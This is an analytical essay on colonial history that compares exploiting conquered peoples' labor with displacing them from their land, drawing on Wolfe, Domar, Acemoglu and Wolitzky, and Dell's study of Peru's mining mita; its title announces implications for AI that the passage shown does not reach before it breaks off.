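# Exploitation versus displacement in colonial history, and what it suggests about AI that does not need human labor

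## How does exploiting a conquered people differ from displacing them?

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, European colonial rule depended on conquered people's labor in some places and on their land in others. In the 1570s, Spanish officials counted the men of working age in the villages of highland Peru, because each village had to send a share of its men to the mines. If a village emptied, the crown lost workers. In the 1840s, a sheep farmer who moved his flock onto the grasslands of southeastern Australia could run it without the labor of the Aboriginal clan already living there. The clan used the same water and hunted on the same pasture, so he and his stockmen drove it off, often with guns.

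Peru under Spain was an extractive colony, held for the labor, tribute or goods its rulers could get from the native population. Much of that labor was coerced, meaning that officials used force, law or taxes to get it on terms the workers would otherwise have refused. Australia was a settler colony, where newcomers came to stay and found their own society on land they took from its inhabitants. Those inhabitants were displaced, which means they were driven off land they occupied, whether or not anyone killed them. Some historians call the extractive kind a "franchise" colony. Nancy Shoemaker, who listed twelve types of colonialism in a 2015 essay for the American Historical Association, reserves "extractive" for the pursuit of a particular raw material, such as beaver fur or gold.

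Most colonies mixed exploitation and displacement. Settlers who wanted land also wanted guides, herders and servants. Schayegh (2024) recounts in *Settler colonial studies* that Lorenzo Veracini, one of the most cited scholars of settler colonialism, holds that the two forms are distinct in principle but concedes that they intertwine in any actual situation. Colonies also changed from one type to another. Shoemaker describes how sandalwood traders, sailors and missionaries in 1820s Hawaii each sought their own kind of relationship with Native Hawaiians, and how the missionaries' descendants led the islands into plantation agriculture a generation or two later. Shoemaker generalizes from such cases that colonizers who had a use for native people often came before colonizers who had none.

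### Wolfe's argument

The best-known theory of the difference comes from Patrick Wolfe (1949–2016), a British-born historian who worked in Australia. Fayez Sayegh had drawn the contrast earlier, in 1965, when he distinguished the "racial elimination" he saw in Palestine from the "racial discrimination" of other colonies, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Elimination in Settler Colonialism* (2024). Wolfe took up the idea in the 1990s in an essay on Australian land rights, but later scholars usually cite the version in his *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006).

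The argument starts from settlers' desire for territory. A tax collector has to share a valley with the peasants who work it, but settlers who mean to farm it themselves and leave it to their children cannot. In a 2009 interview that The Pinky Show (2024) published, Wolfe described settlers as being in a zero-sum contest with the natives for possession of the land. Settlers may find native labor useful, but their colony does not depend on it.

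This led Wolfe to his most quoted claim, that invasion is "a structure not an event." A conqueror who wants tribute can collect it once the conquered submit, but settlers want the land itself, and every surviving native community has an older claim to it. The taking therefore continues after the fighting has moved elsewhere, in courts, schools and land registries as well as on the frontier, the zone where settlers are seizing land that natives still hold or use. The process both dissolves native societies and builds a new society on the land. The colonizers left British India in 1947, but Wolfe saw no comparable date in the history of Australia or the United States.

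Wolfe uses "elimination" to mean ending a native people's existence as a people on its land, though its individual members may survive. The essay *A Structure, Not an Event* summarizes this as the elimination of the native "as native". In Australia, Wolfe traced elimination from frontier massacres to missions and reserves (land that the state sets aside for a native people and controls), and then to the twentieth-century policy of taking lighter-skinned Aboriginal children from their families to raise them as whites. Missionaries described their work as charity, but it also gathered scattered people into one place and freed the rest of the country for livestock. Because elimination can take such different forms, Wolfe distinguished it from genocide, while warning that genocide is always a danger where two peoples contest the same land.

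If killing, confinement, adoption and even the grant of limited land rights all serve elimination, it is hard to name anything a settler state could do that would not. So broad a concept also groups massacres with mission schools, though the difference matters to the people subjected to them. Critical Legal Thinking defends Wolfe by treating elimination as a way to find, in hindsight, the consistency beneath policies that looked unlike one another at the time. That is a fair use of the concept, but a pattern that historians can identify only afterward is a poor basis for prediction.

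### Black ancestry and Indian ancestry in American law

Wolfe's strongest evidence comes from the United States, where the same settlers wanted labor from Africans and land from Indians. If colonizers treat a people according to what they want from them, lawmakers should have classified the two groups' mixed-race children in opposite ways, and Wolfe argued that they did.

Virginia's statute of 1662, which other colonies followed, made a child's status depend on the mother's. Wolfe overstated the case when he said in the interview that one enslaved parent, of either sex, was almost always enough to make a child a slave. But the rule still gave owners the incentive he had in mind, since an enslaved woman's child added to her owner's workforce even when the father was free and white. Owners had a stake in their slaves' survival. Slaves were "carefully—albeit not kindly—preserved," as Wolfe (2013)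 put it in *The Settler Complex*, and their numbers kept growing after imports ended in 1808.

An Indian child did not add to anyone's workforce but was one more person with a claim to land. For Indians the rule was reversed, and white ancestry diluted Indian identity. When the federal government divided reservations into private plots in the late nineteenth century, officials began to measure Indian identity by fractions of descent, or "blood quantum." Hawaii similarly requires applicants for a Native Hawaiian homestead lease to show at least half Native Hawaiian ancestry. Virginia's 1924 marriage law applied both principles. One African ancestor, however remote, made a person Black, but a clause known as the Pocahontas exception allowed descendants of Pocahontas and her English husband, John Rolfe, to remain white.

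The Virginia law is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 1924 slavery had been over for almost sixty years and no one stood to gain a worker from the one-drop rule. Wolfe's answer was that race is a "trace of history," a classification that outlives the economic relationship behind it. He may be right, but the law's exception may also have existed for a more local reason, because prominent Virginia families were proud of their descent from Pocahontas. The seventeenth-century rule on slave births supports him better because owners gained from it immediately.

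### The objection that elimination and exploitation went together

Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, disputed the theory's central claim that settler colonialism differs in kind from other colonialism because settlers eliminate natives instead of exploiting them. Englert argued that settler colonies did both and that some moved from one to the other. In a shorter piece for Developing Economics, *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020), Englert named Algeria, South Africa and Mexico as settler regimes that grew mainly by exploiting the native population and that Wolfe's followers had tended to ignore. The historian Robin D. G. Kelley made a similar point about South Africa, where settlers took the native population's land and also wanted their labor. This neglect is visible in the field's main journal, which published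 243 articles between 2011 and 2021. Schayegh found that 84 percent of them dealt with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Israel/Palestine, while five were about South Africa alone.

Wolfe never denied that settlers used native workers, but he argued that this was not their primary relationship with natives, and that where it was, the place was not a settler colony. French Algeria and British Rhodesia had settlers, he said in 2009, but those settlers were minorities who depended completely on native labor. In 2013 he wrote that colonists elsewhere usually tried native labor first but soon gave it up, because it was unwise to rely on people they were also trying to get rid of. Enslaved natives also died in great numbers from imported disease, and they could run away to kin who lived nearby and knew the country. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, the founder of New Orleans,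 reasoned similarly when he proposed trading local Indians for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean. He argued that Indians could not escape from an island, and that Africans in Louisiana would be too afraid of the surrounding Indians to try. Wolfe allowed exceptions, including Andean mining and the Aboriginal stockmen of the cattle industry in Australia, the country on which he modeled his theory.

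The first part of this defense is close to circular, because if every colony that lived off native labor is excluded from the category, no colony can count against the claim that settler colonies eliminate the natives. Schayegh makes a related complaint that the field has defined settler colonies by their success, so Algeria hardly matters to the theory because its settlers stayed a minority and finally lost. The second part is more useful because it gives reasons, which may not apply in every colony. Wolfe's claim can then be restated as a conditional, that settlers tended to remove the natives if they could do without their labor, and otherwise tended to keep them on harsh terms. Algeria and South Africa would then be evidence for the claim instead of being excluded, and a colony whose rulers destroyed workers they needed would be evidence against it.

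Another objection is that colonizers' need for labor often did not keep conquered people alive. In the Congo Free State, the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium, managers enforced work so brutally that several hundred thousand people died, and perhaps millions. Some extractive colonies were far deadlier than some settler colonies, and Schayegh concludes that exploitation and elimination are overlapping variants of one approach, in which native bodies are always expendable. He is right that one cannot tell the kind of colony from its death toll, but the colonizers' incentives still differed. Schayegh notes that colonial governments fought sleeping sickness chiefly to preserve their labor supply, while the Australian sheep farmer had no comparable reason to care whether the clan was healthy.

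### What epidemic disease did to the comparison

Much of the death in the Americas came from disease and required no decision by anyone. Europeans brought smallpox, measles, influenza and bubonic plague to populations that had never been exposed to them. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) pooled 119 published regional estimates and put the population before 1492 at 60.5 million, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the values) of 44.8 to 78.2 million. Over the following century, the population fell by about 90 percent. In an article for PRI (2019), the researchers estimated that 56 million people had died by the beginning of the 1600s, around a tenth of the world's population at the time.

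The wide range is one reason for caution. Another is that the paper attributes the loss to epidemics, but comparing populations before and after cannot show how many people died of smallpox rather than war, hunger or overwork. These causes also worsened one another, since people whom colonists had starved or enslaved were less likely to survive an infection.

Disease blurs the line between exploiting and displacing, partly because it emptied land. Koch and colleagues estimated that each person had used about one hectare, so losses on this scale imply that more than 50 million hectares of fields and other managed ground fell out of use. What later settlers saw as wilderness was often this abandoned land, and they could take it without anyone having been driven out. Disease could also leave colonizers who wanted to live off native labor with too few natives to supply it. They might then demand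 more from the survivors or bring in workers from elsewhere. A region could end up with few natives and many newcomers even though no one in authority had wanted that outcome, so the colonizers' treatment of the survivors is better evidence of their purposes than the size of the population loss.

Disease also affects comparisons between continents. As Wolfe pointed out, Africans lived near enough to Europe to have shared its diseases for centuries, and they did not die of them on the scale that indigenous Americans did. Settlers in Africa may have depended on native labor partly because so many natives survived. Differences in immunity, which neither group of settlers chose, would then explain some of the contrast between South Africa and Massachusetts.

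### Natives, settlers and the metropole

"The colonizer" was seldom one party with one aim. Veracini describes settler colonialism as a triangle of natives, settlers and the metropole, the home country that claims authority over the colony. Wolfe preferred two sides, native and settler, and counted everyone who was not native as a settler, including enslaved Africans, because their presence helped to dispossess the natives whether they wanted it to or not. This is partly right from the natives' position, but it hides the fact that the enslaved and indentured workers whom settlers imported replaced native workers as well as occupying native land, and that the metropole sometimes opposed its own settlers. In the 1830s and 1840s, for example, British abolitionists and evangelicals called for the protection of Aboriginal people while colonists in Australia were taking their land.

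Neither the natives nor the settlers were united. Some Kikuyu leaders in Kenya forced their own people to work for the colonial state. Among settlers, the sharpest division was often between employers and wage workers. Employers profited from whatever native workers produced beyond what they needed to live, so they had a reason to keep natives close. Settlers who worked for wages saw the same natives as cheaper competitors. According to Englert's shorter piece, settler labor movements fought much more often to further exclude and dispossess natives than to end colonial rule. Schayegh writes that in Palestine under the Ottomans and then the British, Jewish growers employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they cost less than Jewish workers, and the labor wing of the Zionist movement objected.

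## When does a conqueror gain more from keeping people than from removing them?

If settlers removed natives whose labor they didn't need and kept the others on harsh terms, then their choice resembles a comparison between the income they could get from the people and the income they could get from the land without them. A simple formula illustrates this comparison, using invented numbers rather than estimates for any real colony.

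Suppose a conqueror has taken a territory with N workers. Each produces output worth y and needs s to stay alive, so the most the conqueror can go on taking from each is the surplus, y − s. Controlling the workers costs k, which pays for soldiers, overseers and courts. Removing them costs c and brings in extra land rent of R. Land rent is the income that land yields to whoever controls it, apart from the labor put into it. All amounts are totals over the years the conqueror cares about.

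- Keeping the people pays N(y − s) − k.
- Removing them pays R − c.
- Leaving them alone pays nothing.

Let N be 10,000, the surplus 5, k 10,000, R 30,000 and c 10,000. Keeping the people then pays 40,000 and removing them pays 20,000, so a conqueror who cares only about income keeps them. Now suppose the colony turns from crops to livestock and has less use for workers, so the surplus falls to 2. Keeping the people now pays 10,000 and removing them still pays 20,000, so the conqueror removes them. The two options pay the same at a surplus of 3. At a surplus of 2, the people are still profitable to exploit, and they lose their homes only because the land is worth more without them.

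The number of people also matters. With the surplus back at 5 and nothing else changed, the conqueror gains more from keeping people only while there are more than 6,000 of them. An epidemic could therefore lead a conqueror to switch from exploitation to removal. But an epidemic also empties some of the land, which leaves less to gain by removing the survivors and makes the switch less certain. In a desert or a mountain range, keeping people and removing them may both bring a net loss, in which case the conqueror does best to stay away.

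R depends on having someone or something else to use the land, such as settlers, imported workers or sheep. The formula also treats the conqueror as one party, although employers and other settlers can be divided. The other settlers may prefer removal even when the colony as a whole loses by it, especially if the metropole pays for the soldiers. The formula leaves out fear, revenge and law as well. Economists have worked out parts of this comparison much more carefully, mostly without colonies in mind.

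### Free land and forced labor

*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) explains when a ruling class needs force to live off other people's work. Where anyone can have good land for free, a farmer keeps everything he grows. Nobody will work for an employer who pays less than that, and an employer who pays that much has nothing left over. Giving all the land to a class of landowners does not change this as long as land is plentiful and workers can leave, because the landowners bid against one another until wages take nearly the whole value of the output. They can live off the workers only if the government also forbids the workers to move. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two of them can.

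Domar took the idea from the historian Kliuchevsky's account of Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars with large armies. Taxes could not support its soldiers, so it gave them estates for peasants to work. The conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil to the east, and peasants left for it in large numbers. Landowners in the emptying center competed for the workers who remained, and the government gradually tied the peasants to their lords. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The conqueror's own peasants lost their freedom because gaining land had made labor scarcer. Well into the nineteenth century, Russian novelists conveyed a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned his acreage.

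Russian estates had a high surplus per worker and almost no land rent without workers, so no landowner would have gained by driving peasants off. Sheep farming changes that because it uses much land and little labor. Domar considered whether sheep could explain why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death made workers scarce, but he gave up the idea because English wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. By the sixteenth century, however, sheep were replacing crops and people, and Thomas More wrote of sheep devouring men. Landlords whose predecessors had held peasants on the land by law now did better without them. These landlords removed people of their own country and religion, which suggests that displacement does not require a difference of race.

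Domar admitted that his theory left out politics. Free land leads to serfdom only if a government is willing to bind the workers. Otherwise it leads to family farms, as in the American North. Serfdom can also arise without free land, as in eighteenth-century Ukraine, where landlords imposed it when free land was no longer available.

Domar thought the American South fit his theory so easily that the theory was hardly needed, because the South had great expanses of empty, fertile land. But it had been Indian land, and Domar's paper does not cover how it came to be empty. If we add that step, displacement and coerced labor become parts of one process. Settlers and disease cleared the land of natives, cheap land made free workers hard to hire, and planters bought slaves instead.

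### When scarce labor raises coercion, and when it lowers it

The Black Death is a problem for Domar's argument because scarce labor can also help workers, who find it easier to leave a bad master when others want to hire them. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects.

In the model, an employer spends money on a quantity g of "guns," which stands for any means of coercion, including armed guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who turns the job down receives ū − g, where ū is her outside option, meaning what she could get elsewhere. She therefore accepts the job as long as

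expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ ū − g.

Guns make refusal more painful, so the employer can offer worse terms. He pays a wage only if the work succeeds, which happens with probability a, and a rises with the worker's effort. Each additional unit of guns, g, lowers the wage for success by one unit, so it saves him a on average. He adds guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves. An employer who wants hard work expects to pay wages more often, so he uses more force than one who does not. Workers with poor alternatives also suffer more coercion than workers with good ones, even though workers with good alternatives are the most likely to leave. Those workers are more expensive to motivate, so their employers settle for less effort and gain less from guns.

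Scarce labor reduces output and raises the product's price, which makes effort more valuable and encourages coercion, as Domar supposed. It also raises wages outside the coerced sector, which improves workers' alternatives and discourages coercion. In the model, coercion rises only if the first effect is larger than the second. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why population losses had opposite results in western and eastern Europe. Western peasants could escape to towns. In the east, towns were few and weak while western buyers kept up the demand for grain, and landlords tightened their control over peasants.

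Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, tested the theory within a single serf society by comparing 11,670 villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Lords demanded more forced labor where there was more land per household. In the three-quarters of villages with less than 12 hectares per household, 10 percent more land per household was associated with 2 to 3.4 percent more forced labor by people working without animals. The increase was about three times as large for labor that serfs had to do with their own draft animals. Nearby towns gave the serfs almost no protection, perhaps because the towns kept rural competitors out of their trades.

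The relationship weakened where workers were scarcest. Klein and Ogilvie think serfs in those villages needed nearly all their labor to stay alive, so lords could not have taken more without killing them. After the Thirty Years War, lords temporarily freed the most depopulated villages from forced labor. These lords had a reason to stop because they could not replace serfs who died. An employer who could cheaply buy or seize replacements would not have had that reason, so the restraint in Bohemia is poor evidence about plantations or mines with a steady supply of new workers.

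The model also bears on the dispute over whether colonizers took land to remove natives or to exploit them. A native family's outside option is usually its own land. Taking the land lowers ū, which in the model makes the family both easier to coerce and more worth coercing. Settlers could therefore dispossess people in order to employ them. To tell the two purposes apart, one has to look at whether the settlers then kept the people nearby and demanded work from them or drove them out of reach.

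### When killing pays

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) adds a choice that neither Domar's landowner nor the employer with guns has, which is to get rid of the workers altogether. In its model, groups compete for a country's wealth and can decide to fight and to kill members of a rival group. Mass killing is most likely in countries with large natural resource rents, polarized groups and low labor productivity. Killing the people who live above an oil field leaves the oil's value intact, but the goods they would have made are lost. The formula compares the same two quantities, income from the territory and income from the people.

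In their model, mass killing also becomes more likely when institutions limit how unequally the group in power can share the rents. Suppose a ruling group of 60 people must share rents of 100 with a rival group of 40 in proportion to their numbers. The rulers receive 60. If they kill 20 rivals, they make up 60 of the remaining 80 people and receive 75. If they had been free to keep 95 from the start, killing could have gained them at most 5. Productive labor makes killing less profitable. If the rulers also collected 1 from each rival's work, killing 20 rivals would lose them 20 and gain them only 15.

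A guaranteed share is dangerous in the example because the total guaranteed shrinks as fewer people hold it, and the holders' income is protected while their lives are not. The example therefore doesn't justify letting rulers take everything. Colonial land rights often had the same weakness. If a people's claim to land depends on how many of them remain, those who want the land gain whenever that number falls. They can reduce it without killing anyone, through rules such as blood quantum that limit who legally counts as a member.

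The study's evidence supports part of this theory. Esteban and colleagues found that resources such as oil, gas and diamonds were associated with more mass killing, both across countries and across ethnic groups. But all their cases date from after 1945, when most of the governments involved were independent and few settlers were waiting for farmland. Oil is also an extreme case, because a few specialists can extract it without living across the whole territory. Most colonial land produced little without many people to work it. Grazing land was the closest to oil because it needed few workers, so one would expect pastoral frontiers to have been especially dangerous for the people already living there. In farming colonies, one would expect the danger to have varied with the supply of other workers.

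### Where Europeans settled and where they did not

Several economists have compared colonies directly, mainly to explain why some former colonies are richer than others. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) starts with the death rates of Europeans. Where disease killed most newcomers, Europeans could not settle and were more likely to set up extractive institutions, which then persisted. In the formula, deadly diseases lower R, because settlers who die cannot profit from empty land. The natives may then survive as a people for reasons unrelated to their productivity.

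David Albouy disputed the death rates in 2012, objecting that more than half of the countries in the sample had been assigned figures from elsewhere, and that the data mixed soldiers on campaign, who died at much higher rates, with soldiers in barracks. These are serious faults in a study whose method depends on precise differences between countries. They matter less for the broad observation that few Europeans settled in the most malarial parts of West Africa, which does not depend on a regression.

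In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used urbanization and population density as signs of prosperity and found that the colonized places that were relatively rich in 1500 are relatively poor now. They attributed this reversal to the institutions Europeans introduced, which were more often coercive and extractive where population was dense and labor abundant. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) objected that the density measure was badly flawed because it did not properly count people per unit of arable land. Egypt's population, for example, looks sparse if one counts the desert and very dense if one counts only the Nile valley.

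This finding seems to contradict Domar, who expected coercion where labor was scarce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest one way to reconcile the two. If rulers have to build an apparatus of coercion before they know how many workers they will find, the investment yields more where workers are plentiful. In the formula's first example, control cost 1 per person for 10,000 people. If the same apparatus controlled only 2,000, it would cost 5 per person, which is the whole surplus. A conqueror may therefore need a large population to make exploitation worth organizing, and then use more force on each worker as workers become scarcer.

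Neither of the cross-country studies measures what happened to the natives. Johnson (2025), in *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*, defines inclusive institutions as strong economic and political rights for the vast majority of people, and extractive ones as arrangements that concentrate power and opportunity among a few. By that definition, a settler colony's institutions become more inclusive as natives become a smaller part of the population, even if conditions for the natives worsen. Settler mortality and native population density can help explain where Europeans displaced people, but a good score for institutions today does not show that the colonizers treated the natives well.

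Engerman and Sokoloff (2011), in *Once Upon a Time in the Americas*, ask where colonizers got their workers. Europeans found more than enough native labor in Asia and Africa and sent few settlers there. In 1850, by their figures, Britain's Asian possessions had about 62,000 white inhabitants and 97 million others. In the Americas labor was scarce, either from the start or soon after European diseases arrived. The Spanish, who came first, chose the densely populated regions, Mexico and Peru, where they could adapt the hierarchies that the Aztecs and Incas had already used to collect labor and tribute. Those hierarchies must have made these large populations easier to control. The British, French, Dutch and others, who founded colonies about a century later, had far fewer native workers to draw on.

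Colonial powers restricted migration where labor was plentiful and encouraged it where labor was scarce. Spain limited European migration to its colonies from early in the sixteenth century and refused proposals to let poor migrants work off the price of their passage. Britain's mainland colonies recruited as many Europeans as they could. More than three-quarters of those who came were indentured, meaning they owed a fixed number of years of work in return for the voyage, and the colonies attracted others with cheap land. Engerman and Sokoloff argue that scarce labor made colonial elites share land and privileges with ordinary people. The same policy was ruinous for natives, since some of the land that governments offered to newcomers had been taken from them. Each migrant attracted by cheap land also increased the demand for land and could replace a native worker.

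Population figures of this kind are partly a result of what they are used to explain. By 1850, Britain's North American colonies had about twelve white inhabitants for every person who was not white, but that was after more than two centuries of epidemics and settlement. Population density at the start of colonization is better evidence, but it is harder to measure because disease sometimes spread before anyone had counted the population.

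People who survived as workers did not always keep their land, either. Late in the nineteenth century, when land values had risen, Mexico and Colombia took land that Native communities had long worked in common and transferred it to large landowners. Higher land rent led to dispossession there too, although both countries still depended mainly on their own populations for labor.

### States that settle land for security

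The political scientist Lachlan McNamee rejects this whole approach. In *Settling for Less* (2023), he argues that states generally settle frontiers because they are worried about security, and that neither economics nor racial ideology explains settler colonialism. A government that fears losing a border region to a rival or to separatists moves in people it expects to be loyal. In *Why states colonize*, he points out that the word "colonization" comes from the Latin for farmer, and described the Roman practice of sending farmers to hold newly conquered land.

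One of McNamee's main cases is Xinjiang, in western China. McNamee attributes the settlement of Han Chinese there from the late 1950s to China's break with the Soviet Union, which left the government with a long and newly dangerous border. The policy could begin without any increase in hunger for land or hostility to the region's Muslims. The formula can include this motive as a value V, for a secure border, added to the state's gain from removal. In the example where the state gains 40,000 from keeping people and 20,000 from removing them, it would remove productive workers if it valued security at more than 20,000. McNamee adds a reason for governments to pay for settlement on land that would never repay the cost.

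Settlers have their own aims, which seldom include guarding a border. Cooper (2024), reviewing Lachlan McNamee's *Settling for Less*, writes that McNamee shows settlers often did not go where the state wanted them and drew it into dangerous confrontations with indigenous people. They also stayed in places after they had stopped being useful to the state. By the 1980s, Han Chinese who were free to choose preferred the growing cities to Xinjiang. McNamee argues that states generally lose the power to colonize as they become richer, because free land no longer attracts anyone, as when Australia failed to settle New Guinea.

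This theory is most useful in separating settlers from the state, which corrects a fault in the formula. Its rejection of economics is less convincing, because McNamee's own explanation of why settlement stops is that settlers stay home when they can earn more there. Governments in these cases also directed settlers to places with valuable minerals, as well as to exposed borders.

Another problem is the theory's narrow scope. McNamee uses "colonization" only for state building in which settlers displace indigenous people, and calls the rule of territory without displacement "imperialism." A theory built on that definition can explain when states send settlers and when they fail, but it does little to explain why a conqueror would keep indigenous people as workers. Cooper notes that the book almost entirely leaves out Algeria, Kenya and South Africa, where settlers lived alongside a large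 indigenous workforce. There is also almost nothing in it about the Soviet Union, which was modernizing rapidly when it deported whole peoples and resettled others. Cooper also objects that the timing doesn't fit, because Europe had been urbanizing since the eighteenth century, while most of the colonial empires ended between 1945 and 1965, and settler colonies and extractive ones ended together.

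### How to tell the explanations apart

Much of the colonial record fits several of these theories at once, because settlers often wanted the same land that a government wanted to secure. The theories' predictions differ more clearly when one condition changes and the others do not.

Suppose the price of wool doubles on a quiet frontier with no foreign rival nearby. The keep-or-remove comparison implies that settlers will drive natives off the pasture, and so does Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's theory if it is extended from oil to grazing land. On McNamee's theory, the government has no reason of its own to encourage the settlers, and may try to hold them back if it expects to pay for the resulting war. If officials organized the clearing themselves, that would count against McNamee. If they protested but settlers cleared the land anyway, the case would support both McNamee's division between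 settlers and state and the economic explanation of the settlers' motives.

In the reverse case, a rival power arrives at the border of poor, dry country. No one expects much rent from the land, so the economic theories imply that the conqueror will leave the inhabitants alone. Only McNamee would expect the state to subsidize settlers there and lose interest once the danger had passed.

Theories about labor predict different outcomes when a native population collapses. Domar would expect employers to further restrict the survivors' freedom to leave, if the government is willing to help. Acemoglu and Wolitzky would expect this only where the survivors have nowhere better to go. Engerman and Sokoloff would expect employers to ship in workers from elsewhere. Once those workers arrive, employers have much less reason to protect the remaining natives. Under the settler-mortality theory, the newcomers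 will be Europeans only where Europeans can survive.

None of the economic theories predicts that a government would destroy workers whom its own employers want and cannot replace. McNamee's theory could allow for it if the government believed it was about to lose the territory.

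## How did Spain live off Indigenous labor in the Americas?

The men who conquered Mexico and Peru for Spain mostly financed their own expeditions and expected a reward. The Crown had little money, so it gave them encomiendas. An encomienda entitled its holder, the encomendero, to the tribute and labor of named native communities. In return, he was supposed to protect them and teach them the Catholic faith. He did not own their land and could not sell the grant, so he was left with nothing if the people died or fled. Abad and Maurer (2021), in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America*, estimate that about a fifth of the native population was under the system at its peak. Healthy men between 18 and 50 owed the tribute and labor, and at first each encomendero decided how much to take.

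### Native lords and old tribute lists

Before the conquest, towns in central Mexico owed goods to the Aztec rulers or to their rivals, and local nobles could demand a limited amount of work from peasants. In Peru, the Inca state required married men to work for it for several months a year. Aztec officials kept painted lists of what each town owed, and Inca officials kept accounts on knotted cords. In 1536 the Crown forbade Spaniards to take more tribute than people had given before the conquest, and applying that limit required knowing the old amounts.

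Spain relied heavily on native lords, whom the Spanish called caciques, to gather tribute and later conscripts, and to try to stop people from leaving. In return, Spain exempted them and their eldest sons from the encomienda and let them keep some of what they extracted. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) uses tribute records from 1572 for 65 districts in southern Peru. Caciques' salaries took about 4 percent of the revenue, while encomenderos received 63 percent, priests 20 percent and Spanish magistrates 13 percent. Salaries understate what the caciques gained, but they help explain why the cost of control was so low.

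Ordinary villagers bore more of the burden. In *Unequal Burden*, Guardado (2024) found that Peruvian communities that faced more regressive colonial taxes have a disproportionate number of Inca noble surnames today. Guardado attributes this to poorer families having fewer children, dying sooner or moving away.

### From private grants to labor drafts

As more Spaniards arrived, those without encomiendas demanded workers too. In Mexico, officials met the demand with the repartimiento, a rotating labor draft. After reforms in 1549 barred private encomenderos from taking tribute as labor, officials sent a new group of about 2 percent of native men to work for private landowners each week. By the 1560s the draft supplied roughly 2,400 workers a week to 114 farms in the Valley of Mexico.

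The largest draft served the silver mines of Potosí, more than 4,000 meters up in what is now Bolivia. Mine owners there had relied on free workers in the 1550s, until epidemics made labor scarce and wages rose. In 1573 Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy (the king's governor) of Peru, set up the draft, called the mita. He borrowed the name from the Incas, whose own draft had kept most workers near home. Toledo's draft required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men each year to Potosí or to Huancavelica, which produced the mercury for refining silver. The quotas were 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. A cacique who could not find enough men had to pay silver for substitutes.

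Conscripts served for a year, working one week in three. Some traveled up to 1,000 kilometers each way. Seven thousand people from the province of Chucuito, including wives and children, made a two-month journey with 40,000 llamas. Conscripts earned between a third and a half of an ordinary laborer's wage, which was too little to live on, so they depended on support from their villages. The Crown therefore had a reason to protect village land, because without it the mines would have had to pay more.

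### What happened on either side of the mita boundary

To test whether the draft had lasting effects, Dell compared villages just inside the mita zone, which had sent a seventh of their men, with villages just outside it, which had sent none. Much of the boundary follows a steep drop in altitude, which would make comparisons there misleading, so Dell studied only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic makeup do not change at the boundary. Tribute rates on the two sides of this stretch also did not differ significantly in 1572, before the mita began.

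The method is called regression discontinuity. In simplified form, Dell estimated

outcome = α + γ × mita + f(location) + other controls + error,

where "mita" is 1 for a district inside the line and 0 for one outside. The function f(location) accounts for conditions that change gradually across the map, so γ measures the sudden jump at the boundary. Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 percent lower on the mita side. Stunting, meaning very low height for age, was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren, in a region where it affected 40 percent of them. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it comes from a census of children's heights, while the consumption survey reached only about a quarter of the districts. With the most flexible controls for location, the consumption gap was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

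Dell's proposed explanation is land tenure. Large landowners did not want to give up their workers for a year, so the Crown discouraged haciendas (estates with a resident workforce) inside the mita zone and supported communal landholding. In 1689 mita districts had about one hacienda each, and Dell estimates they would have had some 11 more without the draft. Outside the zone, landowners with secure titles lobbied for roads, which still help small farmers reach markets. After the mita ended in 1812, Peru abolished communal tenure without giving peasants titles they could enforce. When land values rose late in the nineteenth century, estate owners took peasant land through lawsuits and by force. Native communities had lost some protection when the state stopped needing their men's labor, which made them much easier to dispossess.

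Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history*, dispute that forced labor had a lasting effect. They compared 500 native settlements across Peru and found that it did grave harm, but that its effects had nearly disappeared before colonial rule ended. In an essay about that work, *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), they object that Dell assigned whole colonial provinces to modern districts, although provincial borders shifted as people moved. Their own map shows no clean line between drafted and exempt villages, which are scattered among each other. They also found that the result on roads did not hold up in a different sample.

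This objection is serious because the method needs a sharp boundary. But random mistakes about which villages sent men would usually hide a difference, so they do not easily explain why Dell found one. The weakest part of Dell's explanation is the link from haciendas to roads to present incomes, which she offers as a hypothesis. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, found that the gap had widened over two decades, but that cash transfers had removed it among the youngest and poorest households.

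### Why being needed did not protect people

Estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest range from about 5 million to 25 million, but most historians think only one or two million remained by the early seventeenth century. For Peru, the historian Noble David Cook estimated about 9 million people in 1520 and 600,000 a century later. Toledo's census of 1572 recorded 1,077,697 native people, so most of Peru's loss came before the mita began. Epidemics were probably the main cause, but those were also years of conquest, civil war and largely unregulated encomiendas. Spanish officials at the time blamed the encomenderos for taking too much.

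Later counts in the mita provinces showed 45 to 80 percent fewer men than in 1572. These counts are poor evidence because local officials hid workers from the state to use their labor themselves. Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse*, instead used modern surnames to look for evidence of the population loss. Andeans had no surnames until Spanish priests baptized them in large numbers after the conquest. Children took their father's surname, so if every man with a particular surname left a district or died without sons, the name disappeared there and later population growth could not bring it back.

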